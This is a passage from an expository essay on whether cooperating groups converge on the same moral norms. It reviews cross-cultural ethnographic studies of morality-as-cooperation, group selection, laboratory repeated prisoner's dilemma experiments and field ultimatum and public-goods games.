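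Gintis replies that people are willing, within limits, to follow a norm at their own expense. Suppose a police officer gets a reward worth 10 for reporting a crime, but a bribe or loyalty sometimes makes it worth 12 to keep quiet. An officer who values honesty at more than 2 will still report it. When people are otherwise indifferent, even a tiny inclination to comply is enough. Lahno answers that this adds a motive from outside standard rational choice theory. That seems correct, but it matters only to someone who wants the theory to explain everything.

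In *The Normativity of Institutions*, Guala denies that institutions need to feel binding and argues that a sense of obligation has too many sources for a single theory to cover. He thinks it's enough to represent how that feeling affects behaviour. This defends the theory well as an account of coordination, but the feeling also affects whether norms converge. Someone who thinks it's wrong to take a site from its holder may refuse to adopt a neighbouring village's rule even when switching would benefit him.

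## The case that cooperating groups arrive at the same rules

People in very different societies praise many of the same things, such as looking after relatives, paying debts and leaving other people's belongings alone. If groups could settle on almost any norm, we might instead expect some of them to admire people who never repay a favour or who steal from their friends. One explanation for the similarity is that all human groups face the same few problems of cooperation, each with its own kind of solution. Another is that groups with better norms outlast the others or get copied by them.

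### Seven problems and seven rules

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, set out a theory they call *morality-as-cooperation*. It holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation that keep recurring in human life. They use game theory and evolutionary biology to identify the problems, and derive a rule from each:

| Rule | Problem behind it |
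|---|---|
| Help your family | Relatives share genes, so natural selection can favour helping them |
| Help your group | Coordination problems, in which people gain by acting together |
| Return favours | The repeated prisoner's dilemma and similar games, in which people are tempted to take without giving |
| Be brave | Contests, in which a show of strength can settle a dispute without a fight |
| Respect your superiors | The same contests, from the side of the person who gives way |
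| Divide disputed resources fairly | Bargaining over something people can split |
| Respect possession | Conflict over something that people can settle by who had it first |

The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard these seven kinds of behaviour as morally good, though societies may rank them differently. A society that depends heavily on trade with strangers, for example, should care more about reciprocity than one where people deal mostly with relatives.

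Curry and colleagues allow one kind of exception, where people may condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. This exception is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender could explain many counterexamples as conflicts between two of the seven rules.

### Evidence from ethnographic records

Curry and colleagues tested their prediction on the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. Their sample of 60 societies from six regions was designed to represent humanity as well as possible. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year.

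They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and noted where it presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

This produced 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of the owner. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respecting property as good.

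The near absence of negative judgements is stronger evidence than the number of societies in which each rule appeared. An ethnography may omit a rule because nobody asked about it, and Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs of ethnography. But if many societies despised people who returned favours, ethnographers would probably have noticed.

The coding probably made positive judgements somewhat more likely, because a paragraph that merely mentioned "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval. The coders also found fairness hard to identify. Their initial agreement score was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for fairness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The third coder had counted sharing in general, but the category was meant for cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute.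 The final data included only 17 paragraphs on fairness, from nine societies.

Sampling is also a problem, because neighbouring societies may have the same rule only because one learned it from the other, so they don't count as independent cases. Choosing 60 widely spread societies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that such databases also suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

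Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the study to 256 societies with a computer program that counted words associated with each rule. They then used the earlier hand-coded paragraphs to estimate which word counts indicated that a rule was present. The percentages of societies in which each method found the rules were as follows:

| Rule | By hand, 60 societies | By machine, same 60 | By machine, all 256 |
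|---|---|---|---|
| Help your family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Help your group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Return favours | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Be brave (the machine also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect your superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Divide disputed resources fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect possession | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The program was a poor substitute for human coders. It marked 579 paragraphs from the original societies as being about family values, but the coders had found family values in only 110 of them. It also couldn't distinguish praise from blame, and would give "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably made similar errors in the new societies, so the true frequencies are probably similar too. That is plausible, but the larger study mainly shows that ethnographers write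 about these subjects nearly everywhere. The evidence that people approve of the behaviour still comes from the original 60 societies.

Other critics object that much of morality isn't about cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the 2019 study, mentions sexual morality and the treatment of the dead, and *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* says the theory neglects disgust. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite India's prohibition on killing cows. Curry and colleagues reply that people may see cows as family, as symbols of their group or as deserving gratitude. With that many explanations available, it's hard to think of a moral rule the theory couldn't accommodate. A simpler possibility, based on Boyd and Richerson's result about punishment, is that groups can enforce rules that don't help anyone cooperate.

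### Competition between groups

Even if every group starts with a different norm, some may do better than others. In a teaching module, the Cultural Evolution Society describes how selection could then act on equilibria. Separate groups settle on different equilibria and pass them on, and the equilibria that serve their groups better persist or spread to other groups.

This argument doesn't require anyone to sacrifice their own interests. Suppose everyone in one village uses grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and everyone in another always defects. At δ = 0.9, no one in either village gains by breaking the norm alone. But the cooperative village is three times as productive, so it may grow faster, drive out its neighbour or attract imitators.

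Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have developed this argument in most detail for imitation. Collins writes in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection* that they showed a beneficial norm can spread from a single group to many others, fairly quickly and under a wide range of conditions, if people sometimes copy better-off members of neighbouring groups.

How easily this happens depends on the game. In the village of defectors, grim trigger becomes the better strategy once about 6% of people use it, so a few imitators could be enough to convert everyone else. In the stag hunt described earlier, two-thirds of a village of hare hunters would have to switch to stag before the others had any reason to follow, and a few people copying a richer village would go hungry.

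The groups also have to stay different long enough for selection to act on them. Migration could reduce the differences, but strong norms can withstand a lot of it. If nine-tenths of the people in the cooperative village were newcomers who always defected, grim trigger would still earn slightly more than defection, and the newcomers would have reason to adopt it. A norm of hunting stag would be more fragile, and would collapse if more than a third of the villagers hunted hare. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others who study cultural evolution argue that conformity and punishment also keep groups distinct.

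Competition must also be fast enough to matter. Suppose that one village in a hundred practises steady cooperation, and that the number of villages with each norm grows every generation in proportion to what a pair of villagers earns. Steady cooperation earns a pair 6 points a round and constant defection earns 2. If the other villages always defect, cooperation spreads to half the villages in about four generations, or a century. If they follow the lopsided rule, which earns a pair 5.5 points, this takes about 53 generations, or 1,300 years. Fishing gear, markets and the fish would probably change long before then. Competition could therefore remove disastrous norms quickly but leave moderately wasteful ones in place for a long time.

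Renegotiation leaves the lopsided rule in place, but selection between groups could eventually remove it. A village whose pairs follow this rule produces less in total than one that cooperates steadily, so it could lose out to a fairer neighbour. But competition does not favour either of two equally productive norms, such as the two villages' opposite turn-taking customs.

Norms that help a group win may also be bad for people outside it. Competition through war would favour loyalty and courage in battle, along with rules that protect members' property but not their enemies'. When a norm spreads by imitation or conquest, groups become alike through contact. Isolated populations would become alike only if some group in each had tried the same rule and competition within each population happened to favour it.

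### Whether any intelligent agents would derive the same rules

Some writers on artificial intelligence extend morality-as-cooperation to intelligent agents of any kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents may want entirely different things, but safety, trade and resources help with almost any aim. Nearly all agents therefore have something to gain from cooperating.
2. Each agent notices which actions by others get in its way, and generalises from these to simple rules, such as "don't kill" and "don't steal".
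3. It then asks what would happen if everyone were free to do the same thing. This test comes from Immanuel Kant, and it excludes actions that benefit one agent only as long as others refrain from them.
4. The agents negotiate over any remaining differences and punish those who break the resulting code.

On this view, the agents should end up protecting one another from harm, respecting property, telling the truth and enforcing these rules. Agents that couldn't reason this way might still arrive at the same rules by trial and error, since groups with better rules would be more successful.

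Kant's test excludes "I may take your things, but you may not take mine". But "the first to arrive keeps it" and "the newcomer takes it" both pass, because everyone could follow either rule and either would prevent fights. Even the custom that lets the older partner exploit the younger on odd-numbered rounds applies equally to everyone. The agents would have to choose among such rules by negotiation, and history, salience and bargaining power would again influence the result.

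The argument also assumes that the agents need one another. If one agent in the prisoner's dilemma were powerful enough to take 5 points every round whatever the others did, its minmax payoff would be 5 instead of 1, and it would have no incentive to follow a rule that gave it less than 5.

Not all agents would face all seven problems, either. Agents without relatives don't need rules about family, and agents that can't be injured have less reason to settle disputes by displays of courage. The extension is therefore most convincing for agents of roughly equal power who meet repeatedly and can harm each other. Groups of such agents would probably develop some rule about who gets what, but the argument gives no reason to expect every group to develop the same one.

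### What counts as a favour, and what counts as possession

The rule "repay favours" doesn't specify which acts are favours. Alfano and colleagues quote two ethnographers who disagreed about the Navajo. One reported that every debt had to be repaid and that people disliked accepting a favour without giving something back. The other reported that help created no duty to reciprocate. Instead of promising to return a favour, a Navajo man had told him, "Thanks, you can do it again some day."

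Suppose Ann and Bob both believe that people should return favours, but Ann thinks help creates a debt and Bob thinks it's a gift. Ann mends Bob's net, and he thanks her and does nothing more. She concludes that he has cheated her and refuses to help him again, and he concludes that she has turned against him for no reason.

Rules about possession vary in the same way. Alfano and colleagues describe Bedouin who saw stealing an enemy's cattle as something to be proud of, and people on Wogeo, in New Guinea, who found it funny when their boys robbed another village's gardens. The 60-society study's coding instructions allowed for this by defining respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues also found considerable variation in who could own what, including whether people could own land or each other, and accept that narrower categories would have been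 less common.

Several of the other categories are just as broad. Helping one's group includes "adopting local conventions", and people everywhere could approve of that while following completely different conventions. Reciprocity includes both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises. Fairness includes dividing things equally and dividing them according to effort, which can easily conflict. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split.

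Curry and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this, since people who can choose between several cooperative equilibria will prefer the one that benefits them most. That is probably true, but in saying so they concede that the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach.

Societies also differ in how they resolve conflicts between the rules. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both valued family and disapproved of theft. But as the philosopher David Wong, another commentator on the study, points out, Confucius said a son shouldn't report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas Xunzi said a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

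### Why broad agreement still matters

Alfano and colleagues accept that a rule can take many local forms. They compare cooperative strategies to eating utensils, which come in many kinds but do the same job. On their view, differences in how a Navajo family and a Greek village repay help don't refute the theory.

This level of agreement is substantial given how many norms the folk theorems allow. A group could punish anyone who returned a favour, or make everyone wear a painful collar. If societies had picked their norms at random from everything they could enforce, some of those 962 judgements should have condemned cooperation, but almost none did. Something besides repeated interaction must therefore be narrowing the range, whether human psychology, the similarity of human problems, competition between groups or a mixture of these.

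Part of the agreement may come from what the words mean. "Stealing" usually means taking something in a way that people consider wrong, so a society that approved of some kind of taking might not call it stealing. An observer could then report that everyone condemns theft even if societies differed in what they allowed people to take. But this can't explain why nearly all the societies in the sample treat some things as belonging to particular people.

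Agreement on the broad rules also makes the local ones easier to learn. A fisherman who moved from Alanya to Punta Allen would know without being told that he shouldn't take another man's catch, and would only have to ask how people there decide whose catch is whose.

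## Which strategies people use in laboratory repeated games

Laboratory experiments avoid misunderstandings like Ann and Bob's over whether mending a net creates a debt. Strangers play a prisoner's dilemma on a screen, where each presses one of two buttons and sees which one the other pressed. The folk theorems allow an unlimited number of equilibrium strategies when the game repeats, and the experiments can show whether people use many of them or settle on a few. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) note that it is difficult to predict with theoretical models which strategies people use when they don't know how long a game will last.

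No laboratory can run a game forever, so after each round a computer ends the game with a fixed probability that the players know. This has the same effect as discounting. If there is a 3/4 chance of another round, δ is 3/4 and the average game lasts four rounds. Players earn money for their points. When a game ends, they get new partners and start again, often many times in a session, so researchers can compare what people do at first with what they do once they know the game.

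But researchers see moves, not strategies, and grim trigger and tit-for-tat look the same until someone defects.

### Plans written in advance

In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) asked people for their plans. A player got 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation paid 32 points in some sessions and 48 in others. The chance of another round ranged from 0.5 to 0.95.

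The experiment had three phases. In the first, people played the game. In the second, they also wrote a plan, with a first move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, but could still depart from it. In the third, the plan determined their moves, so a careless plan could cost them money.

The form allowed 32 different plans, yet most people chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The share choosing each plan depended on the payoffs and on δ. In an earlier version of the study, the estimated shares across six treatments were 12% to 53% of players for always defect, 6% to 36% for grim trigger, and 5% to 39% for tit-for-tat. Together the three plans accounted for 53% to 80% of players.

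As games became longer on average, cooperative players moved towards shorter punishments. The incentives are consistent with this, at least when R is 32. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 18 points, then loses 20 in the next round by cooperating while the partner retaliates. This single round of retaliation is too mild to deter defection in shorter games, where δ is below 0.9, whereas grim trigger deters it from 0.72.

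### Why people often leave a cooperative equilibrium unused

With δ at 3/4, two grim players are in equilibrium whether R is 32 or 48. A player who doesn't know the partner's strategy faces very different risks in the two cases, though. These are the total points that a player can expect:

| | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim, R = 32** | 128 | 87 |
| **Grim, R = 48** | 192 | 87 |
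| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

When R is 32, choosing grim gains 3 points if the partner also chooses it and loses 13 if the partner defects. Grim is the better choice only if the partner is at least 81% likely to play it too. When R is 48, the possible gain rises to 67 points and the required probability falls to 16%. Longer games also lower the required probability, which is 22% when R is 32 and δ is 0.9.

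Observed behaviour broadly follows these belief thresholds. In a 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, the estimated share of players who always defected ranged from 91% to zero across the six treatments. Experiments since 2005 indicate that people rarely cooperate much unless grim trigger is an equilibrium, but that this condition alone isn't enough to make them do so.

A better predictor is whether grim is also risk-dominant, or less risky than constant defection. Suppose we measure everything in multiples of what mutual cooperation adds to mutual defection. If *g* is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and *l* is the loss from cooperating with a defector, grim is less risky when

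δ > (*g* + *l*) / (1 + *g* + *l*).

For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *g* is 1 and *l* is 1/2, which gives the same threshold of 0.6 as before. For Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs, the threshold is about 0.82 when R is 32 and 0.39 when R is 48. So a δ of 3/4 is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium in both games, but it makes cooperation the safer choice only when R is 48.

### Three fixed strategies or a weighted coin

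A 2018 survey, also by Dal Bó and Fréchette, concluded that always defect, grim and tit-for-tat account for most behaviour in experiments of this kind. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, dispute this. They reanalysed the same 12 experiments, with 32 treatments, more than 1,900 people and almost 145,000 decisions, and began by counting how often people cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. The last column gives the averages for the second half of each session, when people had some experience:

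| Previous round | Always defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Only the player defected | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Both defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

In the second row, people cooperated a third of the time after a partner defected alone, although all three strategies prescribe defection in that case. Accidental choices are an unlikely explanation, since the same people departed from mutual cooperation only 3% of the time.

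Breitmoser had already found this pattern in four experiments and called it *semi-grim*. A stylised semi-grim player cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after exactly one player defects, and 0.1 after mutual defection. The idea is that people are unsure what to expect unless both players made the same choice in the previous round.

An average could conceal a mixture of people who each follow a fixed rule, so Backhaus and Breitmoser compared models of individual players. Even when they chose the best of 27 deterministic-strategy models separately for each treatment, the chosen models fitted worse than one simple model with constant defectors and two kinds of player who randomise.

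Their preferred model has three types of player. Defectors almost always defect. Strong and cautious cooperators both play semi-grim after the first round, but in the first round strong cooperators cooperate more than 90% of the time in most treatments, and cautious ones between 20% and 50%. The proportions of the three types change predictably with δ and the payoffs, while each type's response to the previous round changes much less.

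Estimates of which strategies people use depend heavily on which strategies the researchers consider. When researchers match each person to a deterministic strategy, grim is the best fit for 22% of people and tit-for-tat for 21%. When they also include stylised semi-grim strategies, those shares fall to 5% and 8%, and semi-grim is the best fit for 61%.

Semi-grim is bad at restoring cooperation. If one of two semi-grim players defects alone, there is a 9% chance that both cooperate in the next round and a 49% chance that both defect. The penance strategy and win-stay, lose-shift would both restore cooperation much more reliably, but win-stay, lose-shift is the best-fitting deterministic strategy for only about 1% of people. So people tend not to use the strategies that do well in theories about mistakes.

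### Why plans and moves disagree

Dal Bó and Fréchette's form didn't let people randomise differently after different outcomes, so it couldn't have revealed semi-grim. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) removed this restriction. Its 124 participants could choose any percentage chance of cooperating in the first round and after each outcome, with δ at 0.95. In the final phase, 67% of the plans involved some randomising, but 37 people wrote exactly tit-for-tat, grim or always defect.

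Nobody wrote a semi-grim plan, and only 10 people wrote one that fit even a very loose definition. A more common plan was a blurred tit-for-tat, in which players were more likely to cooperate after exploiting their partner than after being exploited. Plans became less random as players gained experience.

The same people cooperated more after a partner defected on them in ordinary play, before they had to write down a plan. In rounds that followed their cooperating while the partner defected, they cooperated 35% of the time in ordinary play, 27% when they had a plan they could override, and 17% and then 12% in the two phases when the plan was binding. Romero and Rosokha suggest that incentives, careful thought and learning all contributed.

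Backhaus and Breitmoser stress that committing to one plan for twenty games changes a person's incentives, because it spreads risk over hundreds of decisions. They give the example of a slightly cautious person who wouldn't pay $4 for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $10, but would pay more than $99 for a bundle of twenty, which is worth $100 on average. Someone might likewise accept risks in a plan that they would avoid when choosing one move at a time.

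Estimating strategies from moves can identify strategies that nobody used. When Romero and Rosokha applied an estimation method that included semi-grim to their own data, it identified semi-grim as one of the most popular strategies, although they knew nobody had written it. Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that this happened because the method lacked many of the strategies people had used. They also simulated populations playing the usual deterministic strategies, and their own method misclassified these as semi-grim less than 2% of the time.

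That reply answers the charge that they mistook pure tit-for-tat players for randomisers, but it doesn't show that their method could tell semi-grim from the blurred tit-for-tat that people wrote. There is strong evidence that many people are inconsistent after a one-sided defection, but weaker evidence that they treat their own defections and their partner's alike. The argument continues, and Andres, Bao and colleagues, including Breitmoser, have set out a plan for another experiment in *Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2026).

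Each method may be accurate for what it measures. People seem to write stricter rules than they follow, giving a partner another chance more readily when they decide on the spot.

### What teammates say to each other

Cooper and Kagel (2023) looked at people's reasons more directly in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. They had 58 two-person teams play against one another, and they read the messages that teammates exchanged. Another 104 people played as individuals. With δ at 0.9 and the payoffs they used, grim was the better choice if the other side was at least 26% likely to play it.

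Most teams didn't have a complete strategy. A typical plan was to cooperate a few times and switch to defection if the other team kept defecting. The plan didn't specify what to do if the other team later started to cooperate, and teams decided that when it happened.

Different methods find different strategies. Judged by their conversations, cooperative teams mostly began with some version of grim trigger, often one that tolerated an early defection. Statistical estimates based on the same teams' moves found more versions of tit-for-tat. Part of the reason is that a team that gave up on its partner and later tried again could look as if it had been copying the partner's moves all along.

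The conversations also show how some pairs moved from one equilibrium to the other. Many teams began by always defecting because they feared the other team would defect. More than half of these later switched to a cooperative strategy, and few went back. They talked about "leading by example", hoping the other team would see a cooperative move as an invitation.

A team that invited cooperation by cooperating alone earned 5 points, 70 fewer than the 75 it would have earned from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation earned each team 105 points, 30 more than mutual defection, so three rounds of it were enough to recover the loss. Since games lasted ten rounds on average, this was a reasonable gamble. The folk theorems don't describe how players reach an equilibrium, but these teams reached one while communicating only through their moves.

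Teams cooperated less than individuals at first but more later. Discussion seems to have caused this difference, because people with a teammate who couldn't take part in decisions behaved much like individuals. Discussion also made teams more consistent. When teammates disagreed about whether to change what they were doing, they made no change 87% of the time.

### Longer memories and forgiveness

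Some behaviour that looks random may come from people remembering more than one round. Suppose a player always forgives a partner's first defection and punishes the second. In a model that uses only the previous round, this player would appear to cooperate half the time after a defection.

Backhaus and Breitmoser tested strategies that look back two rounds and found that the small improvement in fit didn't justify the extra complexity. But when Romero and Rosokha let people write longer rules, some replaced randomising with fixed rules that depended on more of the history. Short memory is therefore a good approximation, but some of the apparent randomness may come from people responding to earlier rounds.

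Looking further back is more useful when the evidence is noisy. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied such games in 2012 and found signs of *lenient* strategies, which wait for more than one defection before punishing. Leniency prevents one accident from ending cooperation, but it can also be exploited. If a player punishes only two defections in a row, a partner can defect every second round without being punished. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner averages 4 points and the lenient player 1.5, the same as under the lopsided rule that favours Row. A population that adapts to noise by forgiving more may therefore need a way to limit this exploitation.

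### When the partner is a known machine

People might depart from the theory because they don't know what their partner will do, or because they find the problem itself difficult. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (*Facing the Grim Truth*, 2026) separated these explanations by having people play against a computer and telling them it used grim trigger. With the payoffs in the experiment, the best policy was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 1/2 and to defect in every round if it was below.

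Very few people followed this policy. Among two groups of students and one group of online workers, only 1% to 3% made the best choice in every round of every game. People did respond to δ. In one student group, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. After the first round, however, they made two common mistakes:

- Between 40% and 54% of each group cooperated at least once after they had already defected, although the computer would never forgive them.
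- Many cooperated for a while and then defected because they guessed that the game was about to end. The chance of another round never changed, so this was no better a time to defect than any other. Experience made this mistake more common.

People still made many errors when they played against a machine whose strategy they knew, even though this removes the problem of choosing among equilibria. Some of the cooperation after one-sided defections in ordinary experiments may therefore come from confusion rather than forgiveness, so it is risky to treat every regularity in the data as a chosen strategy. Backhaus and Breitmoser similarly find that cooperators' responses after the first round bear little relation to what would earn them the most.

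### Steady cooperation, taking turns and persistent defection

People who cooperate in these experiments mostly aim for both players to cooperate in every round, rather than taking turns defecting. If they took turns, they would always defect after being exploited and always cooperate after exploiting their partner, so the two middle rows of the table of observed cooperation would show 0% and 100% instead of 33% and 38%.

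Earnings alone don't explain why turn-taking is uncommon. When R is 32, each player earns an average of 31 points a round by taking turns, compared with 32 from steady cooperation. The threat of permanent defection can also sustain turn-taking when δ is at least 0.52, while steady cooperation requires at least 0.72. But two strangers who can't talk have no way to decide who goes first, which fits the argument that players with nothing to tell them apart will look for a rule that treats them alike.

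Some people always defect. When people could choose any of the strategies that Backhaus and Breitmoser considered, always defect best described 21% of them. In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, where games lasted twenty rounds on average, 15 of the 124 final plans were to defect always or nearly always. Higher stakes for cooperation and longer games reduce the number of defectors but don't reliably eliminate them.

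The experiments therefore support one kind of convergence. People from different universities and countries, playing with different payoffs, mostly based their choices on only the last round or so, continued cooperating with partners who cooperated, and stopped with those who didn't. But the prisoner's dilemma makes it unusually easy to agree on what cooperation should look like, because the most productive outcome also treats both players equally. Agreement is harder for two fishers choosing between fixed plots and daily swaps, because neither option stands out in this way.

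## How bargaining, contribution and punishment differ between societies

University students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo behave in much the same way when they play a game that involves dividing money with a stranger. This could be because people everywhere share a rule of fairness, or only because students are alike. In 1996 the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, played the same game and offered their partners far less than the students did. A team of anthropologists and economists then took several standard games to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *In search of Homo economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) gives a short account of this work, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gives a much fuller one.

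The researchers set the payoffs in these games, so if people in two places play the same game differently, the cause is probably something the players bring to the game.

### What a selfish player would do

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play once, anonymously. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who cared only about money, and expected the same of the responder, would offer as little as possible.

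This prediction depends on which threats are credible. Suppose the sum is ten coins and everyone expects responders to refuse fewer than four. Proposers then do best to offer four, and responders never have to carry out the threat. In a commentary published with Henrich and colleagues' article, Ken Binmore points out that any division can be a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection rules out most of these equilibria, because a responder, once offered one coin, only loses by refusing it.

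The *dictator game* leaves out the responder's decision, so a selfish player would keep everything. In a *public-goods game*, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common fund. The researchers then multiply the fund, usually by 1.5 or 2, and share it equally among the members. If five people play and the fund doubles, each coin a person contributes returns only 0.4 of a coin to that person. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing, although everyone would double their money if they all contributed everything.

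### Offers and refusals in 15 societies

Students in industrialised countries offer 40% to 45% on average in the ultimatum game, most often exactly half, and refuse about half of all offers of 20%. The small-scale societies varied much more. Their members also played anonymously and only once, for at least a day's wages. These are some of the results:

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
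|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (whalers, Indonesia) | 57% | Tested only with invented offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (herders, Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (foragers, Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

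Low offers were common among the Tsimane, Quichua and Machiguenga, but responders almost never refused them. About half of the offers to Tsimane and Quichua responders were for 30% or less, and the responders accepted all of these. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less.

The Au and Gnau also refused offers of more than half, about as often as they refused low ones. Henrich and colleagues connect this with local gift-giving. Someone who accepts a large gift there, even an unsolicited one, owes a debt that the giver can call in at an inconvenient time, so people often turn such gifts down.

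In other societies too, behaviour in the game resembled daily life. When a Lamalera crew brings in a whale, a designated person cuts it into shares fixed in advance for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. In the game, 63% of Lamalera proposers offered half, and most of the rest offered more. Successful Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and go without a share. Hadza hunters also share meat, but largely because they fear gossip and ostracism, and they sometimes wait until dark to sneak it home.

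Proposers did not commonly make the tiny offers expected from selfish players in any of these societies. But a proposer might offer more just to avoid a refusal. If responders always accept an offer of 40% and accept 10% two times out of three, both offers earn the proposer an average of 60%. Henrich and colleagues used the actual refusals to estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most. In about half of the societies where they could do this, the average offer was clearly higher than that. Very pessimistic proposers might still have thought such offers necessary.

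The dictator game gives better evidence against pure selfishness than the ultimatum game, because the recipient can't refuse the offer. The Orma gave away an average of 31% of the stake, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. Responders in the ultimatum game were closer to the selfish prediction, and in about half the societies they accepted nearly every offer.

### Markets and the need to cooperate

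Henrich and colleagues looked for features of daily life that could explain the different offers. They ranked the societies by how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with those outside their immediate family, and called this the *payoffs to cooperation*. The whalers ranked highest, and the Machiguenga and Tsimane, whose families are almost self-sufficient, ranked near the bottom. A second measure, *market integration*, combined how often people bought and sold things, how large their settlements were, and how much decision-making took place above the household.

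Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure. Together the two measures accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. The researchers' equation predicted offers of about 52% for the Lamalera and 34% for the Machiguenga, who actually offered 57% and 26%.

This striking result depends on fewer than twenty data points and on subjective rankings. The field researchers produced the rankings by standing in a line and changing places with their neighbours until everyone agreed on the order. They had already run the games, so knowing the results may have influenced their rankings. Reassuringly, an outside expert who hadn't seen the results ranked the societies' political complexity in almost the same way as Henrich.

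Trading more didn't consistently make individuals more generous than their neighbours. In six societies, people who worked for wages made much the same offers as those who didn't, although Orma wage workers offered more. Age, sex, wealth and schooling also predicted little. If markets affect offers, they probably do so mainly through rules that a whole community shares, including members who rarely trade.

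In public-goods games, two populations can contribute similar amounts on average while following quite different rules. Tsimane players contributed an average of 54% of their endowment, which is typical of students. But students tend to give everything or nothing, whereas only 5% of the Tsimane gave nothing and fewer than 2% gave everything.

### Paying to punish

A responder who refuses a low offer gives up money to make the proposer lose more. This is a form of *costly punishment*, which a purely selfish person would never do in a one-off encounter. Henrich and others later ran more experiments in 15 populations. According to the review *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, they found that people across cultures were consistently willing to pay to punish.

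Outside experiments, who punishes offenders seems to vary between societies. The review describes a study of 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, in which third parties often played an important role, mostly by restoring relationships. A study of 444 offences among the Mentawai of Indonesia found no evidence that third parties punished offenders. Victims usually demanded punishment themselves, although outsiders often mediated.

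The effect of punishment on cooperation varies even more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the same public-goods game. Each member of a group of four got 20 tokens a round, and every token a player contributed gave each member 0.4 tokens. If everyone contributed everything, they each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But a player who kept all 20 while the others contributed everything earned 44.

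Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign them deduction points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and nobody learned who had punished them. Selfish players who knew which round was last wouldn't punish in that round, and by backward induction they wouldn't punish or contribute in any earlier round either.

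Actual players did punish, and a little punishment could be a strong deterrent. Withholding a token gains a player 0.6, so a single deduction point cancels the gain from withholding five. Yet the option to punish had very different effects in different cities. These are some of the average contributions, out of 20:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
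| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Melbourne contributed less than those in any other city when they couldn't punish each other, but more than those in Muscat when both groups could. Players' initial willingness to contribute therefore can't explain the results. In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions.

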